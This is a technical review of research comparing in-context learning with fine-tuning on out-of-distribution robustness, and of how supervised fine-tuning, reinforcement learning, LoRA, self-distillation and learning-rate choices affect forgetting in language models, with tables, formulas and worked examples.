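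The real results were similar. Prompted models, with or without examples, lay well above the line. But the best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best few-shot model. The two did about equally well out of distribution, so someone choosing between them for use on new kinds of text would have had no reason to prefer the few-shot model.

Effective robustness matters more to someone who has only one score and wants to predict performance on other data. A prompted model's SQuAD score was a better guide to its general reading ability than a fine-tuned model's, because fine-tuning raised the SQuAD score much more than the others. This is expected with a zero-shot prompt, since the model has not adapted to SQuAD and its scores should differ between datasets only because some are harder or less familiar.

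The clearest sign that fine-tuning itself causes the narrowing came from GPT models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on small samples of SQuAD. As they raised the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024, the SQuAD score rose and effective robustness fell. The pretrained models were the same in each run, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the trend. The OOD scores may not have fallen, since effective robustness also drops when both scores rise but the OOD score rises by less than the line predicts.

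Most of the fully fine-tuned models used a new head to mark where the answer began and ended in the passage. Models that instead kept the word-prediction layer and wrote out the answer were more robust, as we would expect if an untrained head adds to feature distortion.

Two datasets did not fit the pattern. One came from Wikipedia, like SQuAD, and every model did nearly as well on it as on SQuAD, so there was little robustness to gain. The other was SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results. Prompting gave no extra robustness there, except in GPT-J and OPT-175B, which are among the larger models. That exception points to a weakness in the whole comparison, since the prompted and fine-tuned models often differed in size.

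### The same comparison at equal size

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that earlier studies had compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones. One of those studies compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with RoBERTa-large, which has about a five-hundredth as many parameters and was fine-tuned on the full training set. Awadalla and colleagues had found that size made little difference to the robustness of fine-tuned models, but Mosbach and colleagues pointed out that this finding covered only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

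Mosbach and colleagues tested seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They drew 16 labelled examples from a dataset and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 40 passes. They did this with ten sets of examples. Both methods used the model's own word-prediction layer and the answers "Yes" and "No". For prompting, they compared only the probabilities of those two words, so a model could not lose points by answering in some other form.

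The examples came from MNLI (without its neutral pairs) or RTE, and the OOD test was HANS, the set of inference pairs on which models that rely on word overlap fail. Random guessing scores 50% on HANS. A second test used the paraphrase dataset QQP, with PAWS as its OOD counterpart. PAWS pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from Rome to Paris" and "flights from Paris to Rome". PAWS was of little use because most of the models, prompted or fine-tuned, did no better on QQP itself than always giving the more common answer would.

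The table gives fine-tuning's average lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size. Each fine-tuning run produces many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The experimenters chose among them either by in-distribution accuracy or by accuracy on HANS.

| Parameters | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen by ID score | RTE examples, chosen by HANS score | MNLI examples, chosen by ID score | MNLI examples, chosen by HANS score |
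|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Prompting was not significantly better than fine-tuning at any model size. This is good evidence against the claim that fine-tuning must generalise worse. Results were similar for five Pythia models tested with RTE examples. Fine-tuning was ahead by up to 8 points, except at one size, where the two methods were level.

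These results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning generalises better. Its largest leads are at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, where prompting barely worked. With RTE examples, every prompted model up to 6.7 billion parameters scored close to chance (50%) on HANS. Only the 30-billion model did clearly better, averaging 60.5%, and at that size fine-tuning's lead disappeared when the checkpoint was chosen for its in-distribution score.

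The results for the 30-billion-parameter model also reverse the pattern Awadalla and colleagues found. With MNLI examples, prompting beat fine-tuning by 6 points in-distribution and tied with it on HANS. Fine-tuning would look like the more robust method if measured against a trend line through the prompted models. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperformed prompting at this size both in-distribution and out of distribution, but their own averages for MNLI do not support this.

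### Choosing the checkpoint

Choosing checkpoints by HANS accuracy turned a tie between fine-tuning and in-context learning at 30 billion parameters into a lead of 6 to 10 points for fine-tuning. Accuracy on HANS could change greatly within one training run, sometimes abruptly, and in-distribution accuracy was a poor predictor of these changes. The last checkpoint usually did badly on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI but often did well after fine-tuning on RTE.

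Some fine-tuned models that looked brittle had generalised much better earlier in training, so a poor final score doesn't show that fine-tuning could not have done better. But to find the better checkpoint, the experimenters needed labelled examples from the distribution that was supposed to be new. They didn't need many, since for OPT-13B, accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set.

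Fifty labelled examples are still three times as many as the 16 the model trained on, and prompting was given no equivalent advantage. An experimenter could have used the same 50 to choose a better prompt or set of examples. This could have made a big difference, because prompting results also varied widely. With MNLI examples, OPT-30B averaged 56.7% on HANS and reached 72.3% with its best set. The columns that use in-distribution scores are therefore the fairer comparison, and they show a tie at the one size where both methods worked.

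Mosbach and colleagues also trained on up to 128 examples. In the smallest models, in-distribution accuracy rose while HANS accuracy stayed low. In the larger ones, both rose. This seems to contradict the decline that Awadalla and colleagues saw with more training, but that decline was in effective robustness, which can fall even when accuracy on HANS rises.

A test with 16 or even 128 examples is also weak evidence about training on a whole dataset. BERT learned its word-overlap shortcut from all of MNLI, which gave it many examples from which to learn a rule that almost always works. Large datasets may not always have this effect, though. Mosbach and colleagues cite work in which models fine-tuned on full datasets did well on HANS after enough training steps.

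### Languages that no model has seen

When models are compared on MNLI or SQuAD, it is unclear what they had already seen in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an exact grammar. They tested 18 open base models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

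In one of the languages, each string is a series of five or eight blocks of digits. A block contains three pieces in some permitted order: either 31 or 123, either 65 or 645, and either 987 or 87. So 3165987 can be a block, but 316597 can't, because the 8 is missing. The model received valid strings without instructions, either as training data for fine-tuning or as a list in the prompt.

To score the two methods, Ghosh and colleagues did not simply ask which one gave new valid strings a higher probability. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting puts a long list before the test string, and either could raise the probability of all strings of digits, including invalid ones. They checked instead whether the model could tell valid strings from invalid ones. For every string $s$ they computed the loss $\ell(s)$, which is low when the model finds the string likely. The score is then

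$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\ell(s_{\text{valid}}) < \ell(s_{\text{invalid}})\big),$$

the chance that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the main results, each invalid string was a valid one with a single digit added, removed or replaced, which is the hardest version of the test.

This makes the two methods comparable, because any change that favours all strings equally leaves their order the same. The model learned from the same strings under both methods. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each method at its best setting, using the best of 50 training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the list for prompting.

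Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in-distribution. With about 512 examples, every model, regardless of size, told valid from invalid strings almost perfectly (above 0.99). In-context learning results varied far more between models. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the most that all the models could fit, the average score ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Pythia (0.61) and OPT (0.64) were near the bottom of that range, Gemma (0.69) was in the middle, and Llama 2 (0.77) was near the top.

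Prompting did almost as well as fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In most of the other models it did much worse, and the gap grew with the number of examples. OPT and Pythia, the two families that Mosbach and colleagues used, were among the weakest at learning from a prompt. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods fairly, but prompting might have done better on HANS with a Qwen or Mistral model.

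Even in an invented language, prompting also depended on how familiar the model was with the symbols. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that hardly ever occur in pretraining data, prompting became much worse, while fine-tuning declined less.

For the out-of-distribution test, the models learned the original language and then had to tell valid from invalid strings in five related languages, which had one to five rules changed. Fine-tuning had done better than prompting in-distribution, but here the two did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

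This tie is hard to interpret. In the nearest language, the piece 123 becomes 132. Each string has five or eight places where that piece can occur, so fewer than 2% of the new language's strings are valid in the original. Nothing in the training strings indicates that 132 is now correct, and a model that had perfectly learned the original rules would treat it as an error. In HANS, by contrast, the correct rule of inference is the same in both datasets and only the shortcut stops working. The formal-language test measures how well learning tolerates a change in the rules, and there may be little that either method could have done to handle such a change.

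Ghosh and colleagues also tested MNLI, where the out-of-distribution pairs came from a different genre of writing. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning both in-distribution and out of distribution. They think that natural datasets don't clearly separate the two, and they suspect that Qwen's unusually high scores came from earlier exposure to MNLI. Both concerns are reasonable, but a change of genre is closer to what most people face in practice than a change of grammar, and fine-tuning kept its lead when the genre changed.

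They also criticise the 2022 comparison because Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five passes through the training data. It isn't obvious that this was too few. BERT's developers used three passes for MNLI, and a large dataset needs fewer passes than a handful of examples. More training might also have raised the SQuAD score without improving scores on other datasets, which would have made fine-tuning look less robust.

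### Examples from the wrong source

Prompted models also lose accuracy when their examples and the test come from different sources. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (2025) reports tests on open models from six families in which the examples differed from the test texts in subject area or dialect, or the test texts were designed to mislead. Accuracy was significantly lower than with examples from the same source, and it also fell as the number of examples grew.

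This resembles what happened to the GPT models trained on increasing amounts of SQuAD. Adding examples, whether to the prompt or to the training set, can make a model more specialised to the source of those examples. This is consistent with the finding that prompted models lie above the trend line, since they can lose accuracy under a shift and still lose less than fine-tuned models.

Zero-shot prompts that replaced the examples with a description of the target texts did as well as few-shot prompts with examples from the right source. An evaluator who has only unsuitable examples may therefore do better with none, at least for classification. When Min and colleagues used unrelated sentences as examples, GPT-J did significantly worse on multiple-choice questions than it did with no examples. They suggest that examples help partly because language models are trained to continue a text with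 more text of the same kind.

### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

All these comparisons concern tasks, such as labelling a pair of sentences. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead studied whether a model can use a new fact in ways that its training did not spell out. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then tested it on statements that followed from those facts.

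The best-known failure is reversal. A model fine-tuned on sentences like "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?" Lampinen and colleagues used an existing dataset of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. For one group of celebrities, the training sentences always put the name before the description. The test gave the model the description and four names, and the model had to favour the right name.

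The model answered almost every question correctly when its prompt contained the whole dataset. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, though guessing would have given 25%. The training data also contained a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce after a description, whatever the description was. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a strong bias towards those names, as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

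*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) later removed most of that bias by adding training examples in which the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to output a random name from the dataset. This made every name a possible answer. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question, so the reversal failure is not just a result of that bias.

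Prompting still beat fine-tuning on a second dataset, but by less. The facts in this dataset were comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that a long prompt full of nonsense words was hard for the model to use. When they replaced the names in the celebrity dataset with nonsense, prompting did much worse there too.

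They also tested syllogisms. After learning that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to pick which of six statements correctly related troff to yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions look like natural continuations of the premises, but prompting did much better than fine-tuning.

### Facts that support each other

Most facts in real text appear alongside related facts. To imitate this, Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories of animals and objects, in which members of each category inherited its properties. They replaced the words with invented ones, so that "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes", and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. When prompting the model, they included only about an eighth of the articles at a time, because the model handled very long prompts poorly and many facts appeared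 more than once.

Prompting was better overall, slightly so when the question reworded a fact from the articles and more so on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals this time. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings" has a second way to connect eagles with birds, so it doesn't have to reverse the original sentence.

The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only one fact, the larger category each belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that. Prompting did barely better than fine-tuning on these questions, and both did poorly, so a model can fail to combine facts even when they are in its prompt.

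Model size also mattered. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some types of question, including syllogisms. This agrees with the OPT results, where only the largest model learned much from its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues gave both methods the same facts, but the prompted model had them in its prompt while it answered, an advantage it would not have in a test of stored knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and prompting to an open-book one. The prompted model's high score shows that it can reason from facts in its prompt, which is useful for deciding how to supply new information, but the score is not evidence about what the model's weights contain.

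### Training on in-context inferences

If a model draws the right conclusions from facts in its prompt, it can write those conclusions down and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. They showed the model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals. They also put the whole training set in the prompt, picked out one document, and asked for everything that followed from combining it with the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on the original data plus the results.

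With the added inferences, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on the fictional celebrities. On the network of categories, it often did better than prompting, and it also improved answers to reworded questions about facts that were already in the training data. The added inferences helped the smaller model too. Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences increased the benefit, possibly because a model learns less from a sentence when the previous one has already revealed its content.

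But the added text may contain the very statements that the test asks about. If the model reverses "Daphne Barrington is the director" before training, the fine-tuned model doesn't have to reverse it. The prompted model did the generalising, and fine-tuning only stored the result. This is a good way to add facts to a model, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning generalises well.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this directly by teaching the model two separate networks of facts and adding inferences for only one. On the other network, the method did not measurably improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The added inferences had given the model more facts but had not made it better at drawing conclusions from what it already stored.

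They then trained the model to reason before answering, with a reward for correct answers. This did carry over to the network that had received no such training. On syllogisms in the first network, the model did about as well as it did with all the facts in its prompt. Reversals were harder. Reasoning helped a lot when the model could infer the answer from other facts, but when it had to reverse a single fact, it still did much worse than it did with the facts in its prompt.

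On the fictional celebrities, the model avoided the reversal by always going from name to description. When asked to name a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, it listed celebrities one by one, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those that did not fit. It often failed on the first attempt, either because the right name did not come up or because it misjudged a match.

The reward training used other celebrities, so the fact was evidently in the weights before the model learned to search for it. An evaluator who asked only for the name would have concluded that the model did not know the fact, even though it could give the description when given the name. If pretraining stores facts in a similar way, a test with frozen weights can underestimate knowledge for the same reason, so asking in both directions is safer. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) makes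 a related distinction and shows that altering a model's internal state while it trains on a fact changes how the model can later retrieve it.

The results for procedures were less one-sided than those for reversals. Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on formulas, loosely based on differentiation, and tested whether the model could apply it to new combinations. Prompting was better with very few examples, but its performance changed little as they added more, while fine-tuning kept improving. They describe these experiments as preliminary, but the findings fit the results on formal languages, where fine-tuning also gained more from extra examples.

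### What each study held equal

The table lists the conditions behind each result. The study of examples from the wrong source did not test fine-tuning, so it is evidence only about how well prompting works under distribution shift.

| Study | Held equal | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awadalla and colleagues | Source of the examples, but not model size or number of examples | From SQuAD to 15 other question-answering datasets | Prompting had higher effective robustness; the best model of each kind did about equally well OOD |
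| Mosbach and colleagues | Model, size and 16 examples | From MNLI or RTE to HANS, and from QQP to PAWS | Fine-tuning did as well or better on HANS; PAWS was uninformative |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Model, examples and scoring | From one invented grammar to others with one to five changed rules | Fine-tuning won ID; the methods tied OOD |
| *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* | No comparison with fine-tuning | Examples and test texts from different subject areas or dialects, or misleading test texts | Prompting lost accuracy, and lost more with more examples |
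| Lampinen and colleagues | Model and facts, though long prompts held only part of the data | From stated facts to reversals, syllogisms and little-known categories | Prompting won clearly on most reversals and syllogisms; training on in-context inferences closed the gap |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Model and facts | The same kinds of inference, including facts with no added inferences | Added inferences did not help with other facts; trained reasoning did, but prompting stayed ahead on strict reversals |

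## How much generality is lost under different training methods

Most of the losses described so far came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce fixed answers from people or from another model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. But several research groups have since trained models to similar or higher scores on a new task with almost no loss elsewhere, so changing the weights does not necessarily cause losses this large.

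Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for two kinds of loss from fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code, which is forgetting, or it may do well on chemistry questions like those it trained on but badly on chemistry questions from another source. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point out the ambiguity and use the term for old abilities, whereas Kumar and colleagues used it for shifted versions of the new task. Most comparisons of training methods measure forgetting.

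### Fixed answers and the model's own answers

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on one of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions, or choosing the right software tool for a request. In mathematics and chemistry, the supervised models learned from solutions by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The only feedback in reinforcement learning was whether the answer was right. To measure forgetting, they tested every model on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a coding test.

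A higher learning rate can improve the new task and increase forgetting at the same time, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs each method reached across dozens of models trained with different settings, rather than one run of each. At equal scores on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the model's earlier abilities. The model's average on the six benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that average on all three tasks, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a large drop. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when trained on the chemistry answers.

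*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) found much the same in Llama and Qwen models. The new tasks were IFEval (following exact instructions), MMLU, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised models copied correct answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

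| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
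| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On IFEval the supervised models also gained more, which may account for some of their loss. This can't explain the Countdown results, where they gained less than half as much and still lost about 30 points elsewhere.

Some of this loss is probably format specialisation. In a test of open conversation, judges preferred the original Llama model's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This fell to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning. The supervised model may have won no comparisons because it answered everything as if it were a number puzzle, in which case it could still have much of its earlier knowledge.

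### How far the model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this with KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that two models give to answer $y$. The result is in units called nats, and it is zero if the models agree exactly.

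Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. The base model gives one of them with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.4 of the time. Training could make it always right by removing the wrong answers and rescaling the other two to 1/6 and 5/6. The KL divergence from the new model to the base is then

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\ln\frac{1/6}{0.1} + \tfrac{5}{6}\ln\frac{5/6}{0.5} = \ln\frac{1}{0.6} = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

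Training could also put all the probability on the rarer answer, which would move the model $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$ nats from the original. Both new models are always right, but the second has moved more than four times as far.

Reinforcement learning tends towards the acceptable answer that the model already produces most often, because training rewards that answer more often. If a supervised dataset happens to contain only the rarer acceptable answer, training shifts the model fully to that one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a basic form of reinforcement learning finds the always-correct solution closest to the starting model. Real neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

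The theorem and the example use KL(new‖base). The "forgetting law" in *RL's Razor* uses the other direction, KL(base‖new), averaged over questions from the new task. In the example, KL(base‖new) would be infinite for both solutions, because each gives zero probability to wrong answers that the base model sometimes gives. If both left 1% on wrong answers, and the second also left 1% on the common acceptable answer, the divergences would be 1.18 and 3.20 nats. Both directions rank the two solutions in the same order here, but they may not in other cases, so the theorem does not prove that reinforcement learning minimises the quantity in the law.

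The evidence for the law comes mainly from a toy task that needed so little compute that it could be repeated hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct (a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8). The researchers then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. The divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in this decline ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the same curve fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised training. In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

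In the toy task, the size of the weight change ($R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58) and the change in the network's internal activations (0.52 to 0.55) predicted forgetting much less well. The average distance that features move is therefore a fairly poor predictor of forgetting, as it was of the damage from feature distortion.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels for the toy task had the distribution closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In this setting, at least, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers the network learned to give.

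### Where the explanations differ

Both groups attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself produces during training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still caused little forgetting when the model trained only on its correct answers. A method that used a fixed set of right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. Chen and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model and saw little change in most cases.

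Chen and colleagues explain the benefit by the shape of the distributions. Supervised training minimises KL(target‖model), which is large if the model misses any answer the target includes, so the model spreads out to cover them all. Reinforcement learning, in its usual form, minimises KL(model‖target), which is large if the model gives answers that are unlikely under the target. One might expect the second objective to lose more old knowledge, and in a simple simulation it did. The target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, and the model had a single peak that started on the old one. When the model's overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the supervised objective and by 0.70 under the reinforcement objective.

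The result reversed when the model had two peaks. The supervised objective took probability from the old peak to cover the new one, and overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. The reinforcement objective moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact. When Chen and colleagues put the new task further away, reinforcement learning caused forgetting too. A language model has far more than two peaks, so this is an intuition about why on-policy data helps, and they don't present it as a proof.

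On the KL account, KL divergence should predict forgetting under any training method. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Combining different tasks may have weakened the correlation, since the divergence was often in the tens of nats for IFEval and in the hundreds for Countdown. But there were also exceptions within single tasks. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU answers from the 70B model, its divergence was 48.4 nats and it lost 28.9 points on other tasks. When it trained on correct answers it had written before training began, its divergence was lower, at 39.3 nats, but it lost more, at 34.6 points.

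The second of those results seems to conflict with the idea that well-chosen answers are enough. Correct answers sampled from the original model follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so they should be nearly ideal training data. But Chen and colleagues took only five samples per question, a tiny fraction of what the model might have written. The model may have learned those particular passages, which would explain why it still moved so far from the original. Having the model write new answers before each pass through the data helped. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting.

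### The learning rate

Supervised training can also preserve more generality than these comparisons suggest. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared the results at equal training loss. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability, and their features had rotated further from the original ones. Because the models were matched only on training loss, we don't know whether the low-rate models did as well on unseen examples of the new task. In one case studied by Chen and colleagues, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the training data.

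*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think, if training settings are chosen for performance on both old and new tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, higher learning rates could improve performance on the new task but caused substantial losses on old ones. This is a fair objection to any study that tunes supervised training for the new task alone. It has less force against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings and still found a gap between supervised fine-tuning and RL.

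A lower learning rate is not always safer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of training on worked reasoning at the higher of two rates cut Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3%. One pass at a fifth of that rate cut it to 40.5%, and the model also improved less on a mathematics contest. A second pass at the lower rate made up most of the difference in mathematics, but the IFEval score rose only to 41.6%.

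### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the form of the weight change. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma A B.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank $r$ (the shared inner dimension of $A$ and $B$) is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

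*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. In the table, "kept" is the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The LoRA models had a high rank of 256. The task scores are the best reached, so they may come from a different point in training than the "kept" scores.

| Training data | Full: new task | Full: kept | LoRA: new task | LoRA: kept |
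|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3 | 54.5 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 61.3 | 20.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics questions with solutions | 64.2 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 56.7 |

When trained on code, LoRA scored four points lower than full fine-tuning on the new task but seven points higher on other tasks. When trained on mathematical web pages, it scored nine points lower on the new task and almost no higher on others, so full fine-tuning was the better choice. LoRA did best when trained on programming questions with answers, where it matched full fine-tuning on the new task (49.8% against 49.7%) and lost less on other tasks.

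*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal task scores, but it forgot more with some choices of scale and learning rate. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes a model's output probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, which fits the KL account.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to mark answers, and many datasets offer only examples to copy. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to get on-policy data from such examples. They run the same model in two ways. The "student" sees only a question $x$ and writes an answer. The "teacher" also has an expert's answer $c$ in its prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's:

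$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far. This method, like training on in-context inferences, stores in the weights what the model can already do with help in its prompt.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the model itself with an example in its prompt, and it stays fairly close to the original model. On the tool task it was 0.68 nats away, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised training. On chemistry, self-distillation beat supervised training by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with a 14-billion one, without a significant loss of earlier abilities. With a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than supervised training, because a model that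 small learns too little from the example in its prompt. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training.

Fine-tuned scores can be misleading, because fine-tuning can lower a model's score even on the task it is trained for. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on medical questions before fine-tuning. Supervised training on answers without reasoning shortened its responses and lowered its score to 23.5%, while self-distillation on the same data raised it to 43.7%.

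Even with on-policy data, many small training steps can move a model far from its starting point. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the teacher's influence on each token and penalizes moving away from the original model. On the original set of benchmarks for old abilities, 73% of its scores stayed within half a point of the base model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than standard reinforcement learning on a coding task. Supervised training on the teacher's successful answers again caused more forgetting.

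### Remembering the old task and generalising the new one

Weight averaging, the idea behind a method called WiSE-FT, needs no change to the training. It mixes the original weights with the fine-tuned ones,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}},$$

and the user picks an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Averaging can undo a great deal of forgetting, as it did for the medically trained model that Abro and Tahir tested on school mathematics.

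Weight averaging may not help on shifted versions of the new task. For example, the earlier two-number model was fine-tuned on the point $(1, 0)$ to double its answers. At $(0, 1)$, where the old task's answer is 1 and the new task's is 2, it predicts 1.20. Averaging its weights equally with the original ones changes this to 1.10, which reduces the error on the old task from 0.20 to 0.10 but increases the error on the new task from 0.80 to 0.90. At the training point, the prediction falls from 2 to 1.47. Averaging is more promising when the original model can already do the new task fairly well, because the old weights then help on shifted data too. WiSE-FT came from work on models of this kind, such as CLIP.

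Real training runs can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Qwen3-14B-Base trained on worked reasoning at the higher rate, its score rose from 37.5% to 42.2% on a coding test and from 61.8% to 69.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The reasoning had carried over to new subjects, but the same run made the model worse at following instructions, causing the ten-point loss on IFEval.

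Self-distillation seems to help with both problems. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. On direct questions, it gave fully correct answers 89% of the time after self-distillation and 80% after supervised training. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. Few other methods have been tested on both problems. Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on shifted data, whereas Wang and colleagues tested ProMoT mainly on other tasks, so the success of either method is weak evidence about the problem it wasn't mainly tested on.

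### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

How much a model forgets also depends on how long it was pretrained. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. More pretraining always improved the base model. But after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test and 2% worse on school science than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining". They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

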